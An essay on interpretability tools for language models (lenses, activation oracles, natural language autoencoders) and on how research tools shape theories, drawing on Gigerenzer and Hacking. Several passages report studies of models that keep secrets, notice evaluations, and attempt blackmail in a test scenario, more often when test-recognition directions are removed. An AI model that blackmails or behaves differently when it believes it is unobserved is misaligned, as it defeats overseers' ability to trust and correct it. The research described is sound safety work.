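In March 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model reaches one particular answer. They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the MLP layers. It reads the input of each layer and predicts the layers' outputs from a small number of active latents. They then built a substitute model for a single prompt in which

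- the transcoder replaces the MLP layers;
- an error term at each layer and position makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one;
- the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each word, stay as they were in the original run, and so do the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size.

With all this fixed, the input to any latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the error terms. The graph shows the largest contributions. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers checked this in the original model by replacing the latents for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

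The substitute gives exactly the original model's answer on its prompt, but this is weak evidence for it because the error terms guarantee the match. Without the error terms and the fixed scaling, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer test model gave the same next word as the original model on only about half of prompts. Where error terms contribute heavily, the path begins at an error that nobody can interpret. The interventions are better evidence because the original model could have failed to output "Sacramento".

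Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues gave the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, which any reader could have guessed, but it leaves out the more interesting question of why the head attended to that word.

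Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in July 2025. A head decides how much to draw from position j when it is working at position i by computing a score that multiplies the two activations together. If each activation is roughly a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ zₐ(i) z_b(j) M_ab,

where zₐ(i) and z_b(j) are the values of latents a and b at the two positions, and M_ab is a number that depends only on the head's weights and the latents' directions. A large term then names the pair of latents that drew the head's attention. For Aunt Sally, it might pair a latent for "Aunt" at the end of the text with one at "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt.

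This fills in much of what the fixed patterns left out, but it produces many more terms, since 50 active latents at each position already make 2,500 pairs for one head. The score alone also doesn't determine how much a head attends to a word, because the model converts the scores for all earlier words into shares that add up to one. A head may attend to "Sally" because that word's score is high or because every other score is low. The terms also depend on how good the latents are. If a more specific latent has absorbed the one for "Aunt", the pair that explains the head's attention will be missing from the list or appear under another name.

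## Tools that report a network's states in words

Someone has to name the latents in an attribution graph, but other tools produce the words themselves. Some list the vocabulary items that best match an activation, and others use a language model to describe it in sentences. The lists can contain only items in the vocabulary, and the descriptions can contain only what the describing model has learned to express. The describing model also has knowledge of its own, so even a fluent, true description may be based on that knowledge more than on the activation.

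### Borrowing the model's last step

A language model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W_U · norm(h_final),

where W_U is a fixed matrix and norm rescales the final activation to a standard size. The *logit lens*, which dates from 2020, applies this step to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. It often gives sensible words in late layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and does not replace it.

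The logit lens fails when a middle layer encodes words differently from the final layer. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, and W_U takes the first entry of the activation as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". If a middle layer stores "cat" as (0, 1) and a later layer swaps the entries, the lens will report "dog" at the middle layer whenever the model is about to output "cat". Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

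Their correction, the *tuned lens*, learns a matrix A and a constant b for each layer, so that W_U · norm(Ah + b) comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the toy model, A would learn to swap the entries back. But the tuned lens is in effect a probe whose label is the model's own output, and this affects what it reports. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model may compute "spider" before it computes "8". The tuned lens is trained to show "8" at the earliest layer where it can be predicted, and is never rewarded for showing "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that tuned lenses do tend to skip ahead to the final output in this way.

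### Words that a state could lead to

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, built a lens from causes instead. If someone slightly changes an activation h(t) at position t, the final activations at that position and all later ones shift too. For small changes, the shift is a matrix, called the Jacobian, times the change. The team averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts,

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t,

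and read off the words with the highest scores in W_U · norm(Jh). The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h as it is. In the toy model, J is the swap, and nobody has to train anything to find it. On a single prompt the matrix would also reflect what the model happens to be doing with a concept there. The average shows what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

This *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, gives each token its own direction at each layer. The researchers define the *J-space* as the set of points that can be built from a few of these directions, usually 25 at most. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed persistent, abstract content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Around 25 directions were active at a typical position in this range, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers compare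 the J-space to the *global workspace*, which in one neuroscientific theory makes a small selection of information available to many brain processes at once, including speech. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Their central tests are interventions. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in the sentence about legs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this redirected the answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% of them in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

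To find out whether the J-space was special, the researchers also represented each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about it. They split each average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. The model had to name an item it had thought of in one experiment and answer a two-step question in another.

| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Two-step answer changed to match |
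|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the average | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part had a striking effect given that it made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming experiment and about 10 to 15% in the other. But the lens finds directions by their average effect on the model's verbal output, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changes that output, or that a remainder without them has less effect. The team acknowledges that some link to verbal report follows from the construction.

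The two-step result is better evidence, because the construction doesn't guarantee that "ant" will make the model say "6" rather than "ant". Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the "ant" direction had worked because it already contained some "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Even so, the J-space part was compared with a less influential remainder. The two would have to be equally influential to show that being sayable is what matters.

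### What the lens cannot see

The same paper gives an example of something the J-lens misses. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks its own lines at about the right column, so it must be keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties does not move the line break. If the user asks how long the lines are, numbers do appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. Someone who had only the lens readings from the first case would conclude that the model was not counting.

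Similarly, replacing "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a Spanish passage made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning, while automatic processing happens outside it.

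Another possibility, which the team raises for small numbers, where swaps often failed, is that the model uses information in a form that matches no single token. The team also suggests that one could define automatic processing as whatever does not need the J-space. But then the claim that automatic processing does not need the J-space would be true by definition, whatever the experiments had found.

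The early layers raise the same question, since they may look empty only because the lens cannot read them. The team checked this without the lens by feeding the model blends of two country names and measuring where its activation fell between those for the pure names. In early layers, the activation moved gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it jumped from one country to the other, so something does seem to change there.

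The J-lens was also useful in a version of the blackmail scenario, where earlier evidence had shown only a correlation between a model's recognising a test and its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which it called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Most runs still ended in a refusal on ethical grounds.

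### Comments on the workspace claim

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses that the company invited. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they discussed the work with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey over several rounds while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. They marked the passages of their commentary that deal with later findings. These discussions probably improved the report, but they also make the commentary less independent than a review of finished work.

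The paper acknowledges important differences between the model and the brain. In the theory, separate specialised processors compete for entry and receive broadcasts through recurrent loops. The model has no clearly separate processors, and it broadcasts within a single pass through its layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the results neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out.

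In a summary for general readers, Anthropic went further than the data when it wrote that without its J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position across the widest band of layers. But scores on a multiple-choice exam hardly changed, and performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps.

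The restriction to single tokens also matters, because many concepts take several tokens to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the source text and a first-token clue to generate candidate phrases, then ranks them by how well they match the activation. Because the text helps supply the candidates, a plausible top-ranked phrase is weak evidence by itself. The researchers therefore keep the candidates fixed, swap in a different activation, and check whether the ranking changes.

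### Asking a second model

A describing model can use whole sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations from the original. An oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v to the oracle's own early activation h:

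h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Dividing by ‖v‖ puts inputs from different sources on the same scale, but the oracle then receives only the direction of v. When the input is the difference between two models' activations, a tiny difference is scaled to the same size as a large one.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that other people had trained to keep secrets. One group of models hinted at a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. Another task was to find an instruction that the model had decoded and kept hidden, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.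 The researchers wrote two questions for each task and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

The prompts did not contain these secrets, so the oracle must have got some information from the activations. But it was often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and it frequently answered when it had little evidence.

### Reading or guessing

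An answer is evidence about the target model's internal state only if it contains what philosophers call *privileged* information, meaning information an outsider could not get from the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier benchmarks required such information. The benchmark questions were about facts such as a country's currency. One describer had been trained on questions about activations, and another was a copy of the target without that training. For comparison, the team gave an ordinary copy of the target the prompt and the question, but no activations.

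| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained describer, with activations | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained describer, with activations | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary model, with the prompt only | 64% | 68% |

The trained describer may still have used the activations, but its score is no evidence that it got more from them than was already in the prompt. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. On the currency questions, this method scored 79 to 82%, about the same as the describer's 79%. A describer could therefore do well by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge.

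To separate the two models' knowledge, the team invented people and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's tastes and nationality matched what the name suggested, and the trained describer got the country right 72% of the time. When the team shuffled these details among the people, it was right 3% of the time. In a version with invented names and details, both describers scored zero on all six attributes, including favourite food and sport. The trained describer seems to have reached 72% mostly by guessing the country from the name.

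Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the describer, but not the target, on the invented facts. A faithful describer should have scored zero, because the target had no information about those facts. The trained describer scored between 12 and 45%. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute in the team's expanded set of invented people had at most ten possible values. But the describer could have learned the invented values only from its own training.

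The zero scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much an activation for a name contains about the person's favourite food. Karvonen and colleagues made their own set of shuffled biographies and gave the oracle the activations from "My name is" followed by a name. On the open models, oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14%, and with Claude Haiku 3.5 accuracy reached 35%. The oracles had never learned the biographies, so this is decent evidence that they could read some facts from the activations. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so the facts may not have been stored in an easily readable form.

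The two studies are compatible. Describers can read some privileged information, but a correct answer is weak evidence of this when they could have produced it from the prompt or their own knowledge. Training may encourage this shortcut, since an oracle trained to predict the tokens around an activation is learning to recover text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with that task and with one of the question sets. It proposes a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and training text that the target model wrote.

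### Turning the description back into an activation

Question-and-answer training also needs answers that somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training two models together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation h into text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but a paragraph of English replaces the latents. The reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

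This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers had to start by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. The verbalizer therefore began by summarising prompts, and the style of those summaries persisted.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful round trip shows only that a text identifies an activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a recipe" for every chess game and "a chess game" for every recipe. The reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly. Starting from true summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but smaller errors occur. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A false detail like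 this may still help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code in the exact wording. These tests do not address Šekrst and Geld's objection, because a false claim remains false when it is reworded, moved or translated. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so deleting a single claim is a poor way to check whether it is true.

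The team found that false claims about the input were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a rerun on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Both results could be right, since the models differ, but neither is evidence that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful. Checking claims against the input also does not establish whether they describe what the model goes on to compute. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which audits 1,517 claims from a released autoencoder, explicitly leaves that question aside.

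Editing a description can test more directly whether it captures information the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time. The edit could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. In a better test, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

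The team's five quantitative evaluations still have the privileged-information problem. The researchers say that a model with the full prompt would probably do well on all five, so they use the scores only to compare autoencoders with one another.

It also affects attempts to find out whether a model suspects a test without saying so. In a blackmail scenario, one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe the model's belief to check this. Descriptions mentioned testing less often when the researchers made scenarios more realistic, but a describer that only summarised the prompt might show the same pattern. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers also altered the model's activations to steer its awareness of evaluation,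 and the descriptions again changed as predicted, even in transcripts where the model said almost nothing about being tested. A describer that only summarised the prompt would not easily produce that result.

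## How tools turn into theories

A language model that describes another model's activations can mix information from its own training into the description. Researchers may do something similar when they base their picture of what they study on a method they use every day. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *From Tools to Theories* that this happened in psychology, where methods for testing claims about the mind became theories of how the mind works.

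Philosophers had usually separated the discovery of a theory from its justification, and many left discovery to psychologists. Gigerenzer's thesis connects the two. He claims that once scientists use a method routinely, it gives them new concepts for what they study, and that colleagues who also use the method are more likely to accept those concepts. Either claim could be true without the other, since a tool might inspire a theory that nobody else accepts, or a theory with another origin might gain acceptance because it resembles a familiar tool.

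### The listener as a statistician

Since the early nineteenth century, psychologists had used the idea of a threshold to explain how people detect faint sounds. In this theory, a person hears a tone if its effect on the nervous system exceeds a fixed level, and tells two tones apart if their effects differ enough. Edward Titchener took the smallest noticeable differences to be the elements of the mind and counted about 44,000 of them.

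In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed *signal detection theory*, which replaced the threshold with a decision. They modeled it on the method of hypothesis testing that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed. A statistician using this method works out how probable her data would be under each of two hypotheses, and accepts one hypothesis if the ratio of the two probabilities passes a criterion. She sets the criterion by weighing how serious each of the two possible errors would be. According to Tanner and Swets, a listener unconsciously does the same with the hypotheses "noise" and "noise plus a tone", where the possible errors are false alarms and misses. Tanner called the listener a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, and some of his unpublished diagrams show a little statistician at work in the brain.

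In the simplest version, the sound produces an internal response that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a spread of 1. The average response is 0 for noise and d for a tone. The listener says "yes" whenever the response exceeds a criterion c, so

hit rate = P(Z > c − d)

false-alarm rate = P(Z > c),

where Z is a standard normal variable. If d is 2, a listener with c = 1 reports 84% of the tones and raises a false alarm on 16% of the noise trials. A more cautious listener with c = 2 reports 50% of the tones and raises a false alarm on about 2% of the noise trials. Both hear equally well, but a researcher who counted only the tones they reported would think that the first had better hearing.

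The new theory changed what psychologists measured. As far as Gigerenzer could tell, they had not commonly collected data on both kinds of error before. They also began asking new questions, such as how to shift a listener's criterion. New data did not prompt the theory, since Tanner and Swets admitted that it seemed inconsistent with a large amount of existing data, then criticised the form of those data.

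### Everyone an experimenter

Gigerenzer's second case is *analysis of variance*, or ANOVA, which experimenters use to decide whether a treatment has an effect. They compute

F = variation between groups / variation within groups

and infer an effect if F is large enough. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people find causes in much the same way. Suppose Ann laughs at a comedian. If most people laugh at him and Ann seldom laughs at other comedians, an observer will probably credit the comedian. If Ann laughs at every comedian and nobody else laughs at this one, the observer will credit Ann.

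Earlier psychologists had studied causal judgement differently. Albert Michotte showed people moving dots, and they saw at once one dot launch another, without having to infer it. Jean Piaget distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. Experimenters who followed Kelley told their subjects how often various events had occurred, because ANOVA needs repeated observations. Michotte and Piaget had not used such information. Kelley's followers concentrated on the one kind of cause that ANOVA tests for, and they treated causal judgement as inference from data.

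The way psychologists used the tool also affected the theory. They trusted their data and used them to test their hypotheses. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century had used similar tests to reject observations that lay too far from a theory they trusted. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had worked in that period, he would have described a mind that checks its data against its expectations.

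### Dates and resistance

ANOVA and Neyman-Pearson testing had been available since the 1920s, but experimental psychologists showed little interest in such methods before 1940. By the early 1950s, half of the psychology departments in leading American universities taught the methods of Ronald Fisher, who invented ANOVA. By 1955, more than 80% of experimental articles in leading journals used statistical inference. *Discovery in Cognitive Psychology* (Gigerenzer, 1992) dates the adoption of these methods as tools to the 1940s and 1950s, and the theories based on them to the 1960s and 1970s.

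This order of events is weak evidence by itself. Signal detection theory appeared in 1954, about when the tools became standard. Once four articles in five use a tool, almost any new theory will come after it, whatever inspired the theory.

Better evidence comes from people who had similar ideas too early. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, described the perceiver as an "intuitive statistician" who calculates correlations to infer what is in the world from uncertain cues. Experimental psychologists mostly rejected the idea. Correlation was the tool of a rival group, who studied differences between people, and in 1955 Ernest Hilgard called it "an instrument of the devil". In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a model of perceptual judgement that was mathematically equivalent to signal detection theory, with the same two overlapping bell curves. But neither he nor his followers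 thought of adding a statistician who weighs the consequences of errors and sets a criterion.

Gigerenzer knew of only one case of each kind, and Brunswik had other disadvantages, including an unusual mix of intellectual influences that colleagues found hard to follow. The computer is stronger evidence for the claim about acceptance, because the theory was available long before most psychologists used the tool. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had argued since the late 1950s that human thinking works much like a computer program. According to *How to Explain Behavior?* (Gigerenzer, 2020), most psychologists accepted this only after they began using computers themselves in the 1970s and 1980s. At one Harvard centre in the 1960s, people spent more time debugging and maintaining their computer than doing research with it. Simon blamed the delay partly on psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers.

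### Blind spots that come with the tool

A theory modelled on a tool can also reproduce the bad habits of the tool's users. Psychologists often applied statistical tests without checking whether the assumptions held, including assumptions about how the data were collected. Gigerenzer found the same neglect in research on how well ordinary people reason about probability.

In a famous 1973 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told one group of students that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were the other way round. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Suppose a description fits an engineer four times as well as a lawyer. By Bayes's rule, the answer should be

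(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 63%

in the first group and 90% in the second. The two groups gave about the same answers on average, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignore such base rates.

But the base rates matter only if someone drew the descriptions at random. If the researchers had deliberately picked equal numbers of engineers and lawyers, the answer would be 80% in both groups. The researchers told the students in a single word that the choice was random, which was not true. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues let people draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, people's answers were closer to what Bayes's rule gives than to what they would have been if people had ignored the base rates. Gigerenzer was a party to this dispute and relied partly on his own experiments. Still, to judge whether people reason correctly about a sample, researchers have to find out how those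 people think it was chosen.

A second inherited habit was assuming that statistics gives one right answer to every problem. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue, in a city where 15% of cabs are blue. They counted 41% as the correct probability that the cab was blue, and the typical answer of 80% as an error. Yet other defensible statistical approaches give answers from 28% to 82%.

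### Theory, data and tool in a circle

Gigerenzer and the philosopher Thomas Sturm took up a more general problem in *Tools = theories = data?* (2007; published in Spanish as *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, 2011). Data may not be an independent test of a theory if the tool that produced them also inspired the theory and favours some kinds of data over others.

Kelley's theory shows how this could work. ANOVA suggests that people judge causes from frequencies. Experimenters therefore give their subjects frequencies, and the subjects use them, perhaps because they have little other information. The results then seem to support the theory. Such an experiment could still contradict the theory, since subjects might ignore the frequencies or combine them in the wrong way. But subjects in it cannot judge a cause at a glance, as Michotte's subjects did.

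The philosopher David Papineau asked how cognitive scientists could be tracking the truth if changes in their institutions could persuade them of a theory. He thought it would be a disaster if such changes were enough on their own, but adequate experimental support may also have been necessary. Gigerenzer and Sturm replied that some of this support was possible only because researchers already assumed the theory. They contrasted this circularity with the case for atoms, which rested on findings as different as the fixed proportions in which substances combine and the structure of solids. They did not think the circularity was inevitable, but they knew of no general procedure for escaping it.

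### How far the thesis holds

A theory that came from a tool may still be true, as Gigerenzer himself says. He thinks that knowing a theory's origin mainly helps people refine and criticise it. Sometimes the tool also suits what it is used to explain. Listeners have to make decisions in noise, and their mistakes have consequences, so a method designed for such decisions could well describe what listeners do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that researchers who rely on simple accuracy measures often confuse how well people perceive with how willing they are to say "yes", as in the example of the two listeners. This is a good reason to keep using signal detection theory, but it doesn't prove that the brain calculates ratios of probabilities.

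The history also doesn't fit the thesis neatly. According to *Rediscovering the Past*, Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, had already used bell-shaped error to explain how people tell stimuli apart, and signal detection theory later added response bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets* traces the theory to radar experts of the Second World War. If so, its inventors borrowed from engineers at least as much as from psychologists' routine statistics, which weakens the claim about how theories are discovered more than the claim about how they are accepted.

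Gigerenzer chose his cases because they fit, and many tools never became theories. Gigerenzer and Sturm list some, including fMRI and the chronoscope, which psychologists used to measure reaction times. We can't tell how often tools turn into theories without counting the ones that didn't as well as the ones that did.

### What "feature" means

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) applies Gigerenzer's thesis to neural networks. Because the networks had proved so useful as tools, the paper suggests, it was perhaps unsurprising that scientists also proposed them as models of how people recognise objects. Extending the comparison to the word "feature" in interpretability is an inference from how researchers use the word.

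In 2020, *Zoom In* still treated features as a hypothesis about what networks consist of. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues wrote that they used a sparse autoencoder "to generate learned features from a trained model" (quoted in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026). A feature in this sense is something the tool produces.

Formal definitions of a feature did not simply follow from the sparse autoencoder, and two from 2024 do not mention it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the concept of a feature "central yet elusive" and defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations that cannot be split into simpler factors. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that people can interpret and that the model encodes in its activations.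 Given the word "dog", for example, a model may encode "animal" and "has four legs".

In everyday usage, "feature" has moved further toward meaning a part of the tool. Tang and Saini (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders and related methods consistently produce "polysemantic features", meaning features that respond to several unrelated things. The phrase would be a contradiction if features were indivisible units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* introduces features as units of representation but later lists "dead features" among the problems of sparse autoencoders. These are latents that never activate, so the phrase makes sense only if "feature" means a part of the autoencoder. A latent can also differ from the property it is named after, since one labelled "coffee" can activate on a text about coffins.

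Gigerenzer's claim about discovery fits this history poorly, because the superposition hypothesis came before the use of sparse coding to find features in networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) starts from this hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. It then presents sparse coding, the older method behind sparse autoencoders, as a natural way to find those features. Sparse coding had already served as a theory in 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to the patterns they do.

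His claim about acceptance may fit better. Tang and Saini call these methods the backbone of modern mechanistic interpretability, so many researchers in the field now know the tool well. Researchers who see thousands of readable latents may naturally think that networks are made of such things. This is a guess about people's reasons, but someone could test it by asking whether researchers who use sparse autoencoders accept the hypothesis more readily than those who mainly use probes or interventions.

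Readable latents can also seem to confirm more than one hypothesis at once. A commenter on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* pointed out that whether a network stores its features as directions is a separate question from whether people can interpret them, and the post's author agreed. A network could represent only interpretable things but store them in a more complicated form than directions, and a sparse autoencoder would still return directions.

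Researchers still use "feature" to mean something more than whatever a sparse autoencoder returns. If that were all it meant, the reasoning would be circular, because every trained autoencoder would find features by definition. But researchers describe some of its results, such as absorption, as mistakes, which requires a separate idea of what a latent should have detected. Tang and Saini also measure "feature recovery", which assumes there is something to recover. *Methodological disaster zone* calls each of an autoencoder's directions only a "candidate feature direction", and the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* asks whether the features that researchers extract are the true ones.

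The ambiguity matters most when someone makes a claim about a particular model. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers at Anthropic identified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. Strictly, they found a latent in an autoencoder that they had trained on Claude's activations. When they pushed those activations far enough along the latent's direction, Claude would talk only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. This showed that the direction strongly affects Claude, which the autoencoder alone could not have shown. It did not settle whether Claude uses that direction as a single unit when nobody is pushing it.

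## How to tell a finding from an artefact of the tool

Researchers had better grounds for trusting the Golden Gate latent after pushing Claude's activations along it changed what Claude wrote, because the push might have had no effect. They had checked one instrument with another, which is the test for artefacts that philosophers have discussed most. It works only to the extent that the two instruments make different mistakes.

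### Dots in a blood platelet

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking recalled his first experience in a laboratory. Electron microscope pictures of blood platelets showed small dots, called dense bodies, which could have been parts of the cell or artefacts of the microscope. Biologists mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that they could find the same spot again under a fluorescence microscope, which collects light given off by a dye in the specimen. The dots were in the same places in both sets of pictures. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but after five minutes with the pictures he knew that they were not.

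The two microscopes rely on physical processes with almost nothing in common, so Hacking thought it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same false pattern. He considered their agreement an excellent, though not conclusive, reason to believe the dots were real, but it did not establish what they were. Trust in a microscope's images also did not depend much on theory. Physicists first thought that the field emission microscope showed the shadows of molecules and later learned that it showed a diffraction effect, but they kept trusting the same pictures.

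A little arithmetic shows how much agreement is worth. Suppose a tool reports a structure in 80% of the cases where there is one and in 20% of the cases where there is none. One positive report multiplies the odds that the structure exists by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, a number called the *likelihood ratio*. If a second tool has the same rates and makes its errors independently, two positive reports give

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16.

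If the second tool makes the same errors as the first, it shows the structure whenever the first does, so the ratio stays at 4. The middle row of the table shows the case where the tools behave as one tool half the time and independently the other half.

| Errors of the two tools | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the structure, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 80% |
| Shared half the time | 6 | 60% |
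| Always shared | 4 | 50% |

Sharing errors half the time therefore removes most of the benefit of using two tools. A third tool that shared errors in the same way would raise the ratio only from 6 to 6.3.

Hacking also argued from the way the grid is made. Its makers draw a large lettered grid in pen and ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Because people made the grid to that pattern, they know what a microscope should show. A microscope that shows the right letters has passed a test with a known answer. But the test covers only things like metal grids. Living tissue needs much more preparation before anyone can look at it, and the preparation can go wrong even if the microscope works perfectly.

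### The structure that came from the fixative

From about 1960 until the early 1980s, many microbiologists believed that some bacteria contain *mesosomes*, bag-shaped membrane structures. They could see mesosomes only with an electron microscope, which requires a vacuum, so they first had to preserve the cells, usually with osmium tetroxide. In their pictures, mesosomes often touched the bacterium's DNA. Antoinette Ryter and her colleagues proposed that mesosomes attach the DNA to the cell membrane and divide in two to separate the copies of the DNA.

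Russell Steere had introduced another way to prepare specimens in 1957, freeze-fracture, which involves freezing a sample and breaking it open. According to *The invention of freeze fracture EM*, Steere claimed only that any artefacts his method produced "should at least differ" from those of chemical fixation, as the arithmetic requires.

Nanne Nanninga began using freeze-fracture on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* around 1967. In *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* he recalls finding no mesosomes in cells he froze without fixing, but finding them in cells he first fixed with osmium tetroxide. Conference audiences reacted to this with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. His 1971 paper ended by advising "some care" in interpreting chemically fixed material, which he now says was milder than his real opinion.

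Nanninga saw mesosomes in fixed cells with freeze-fracture, which made it much less likely that the two techniques disagreed because freeze-fracture could not show mesosomes. Osmium might still have made existing mesosomes visible without creating them, but later experiments made this harder to believe by showing that the fixatives directly damage bacterial membranes.

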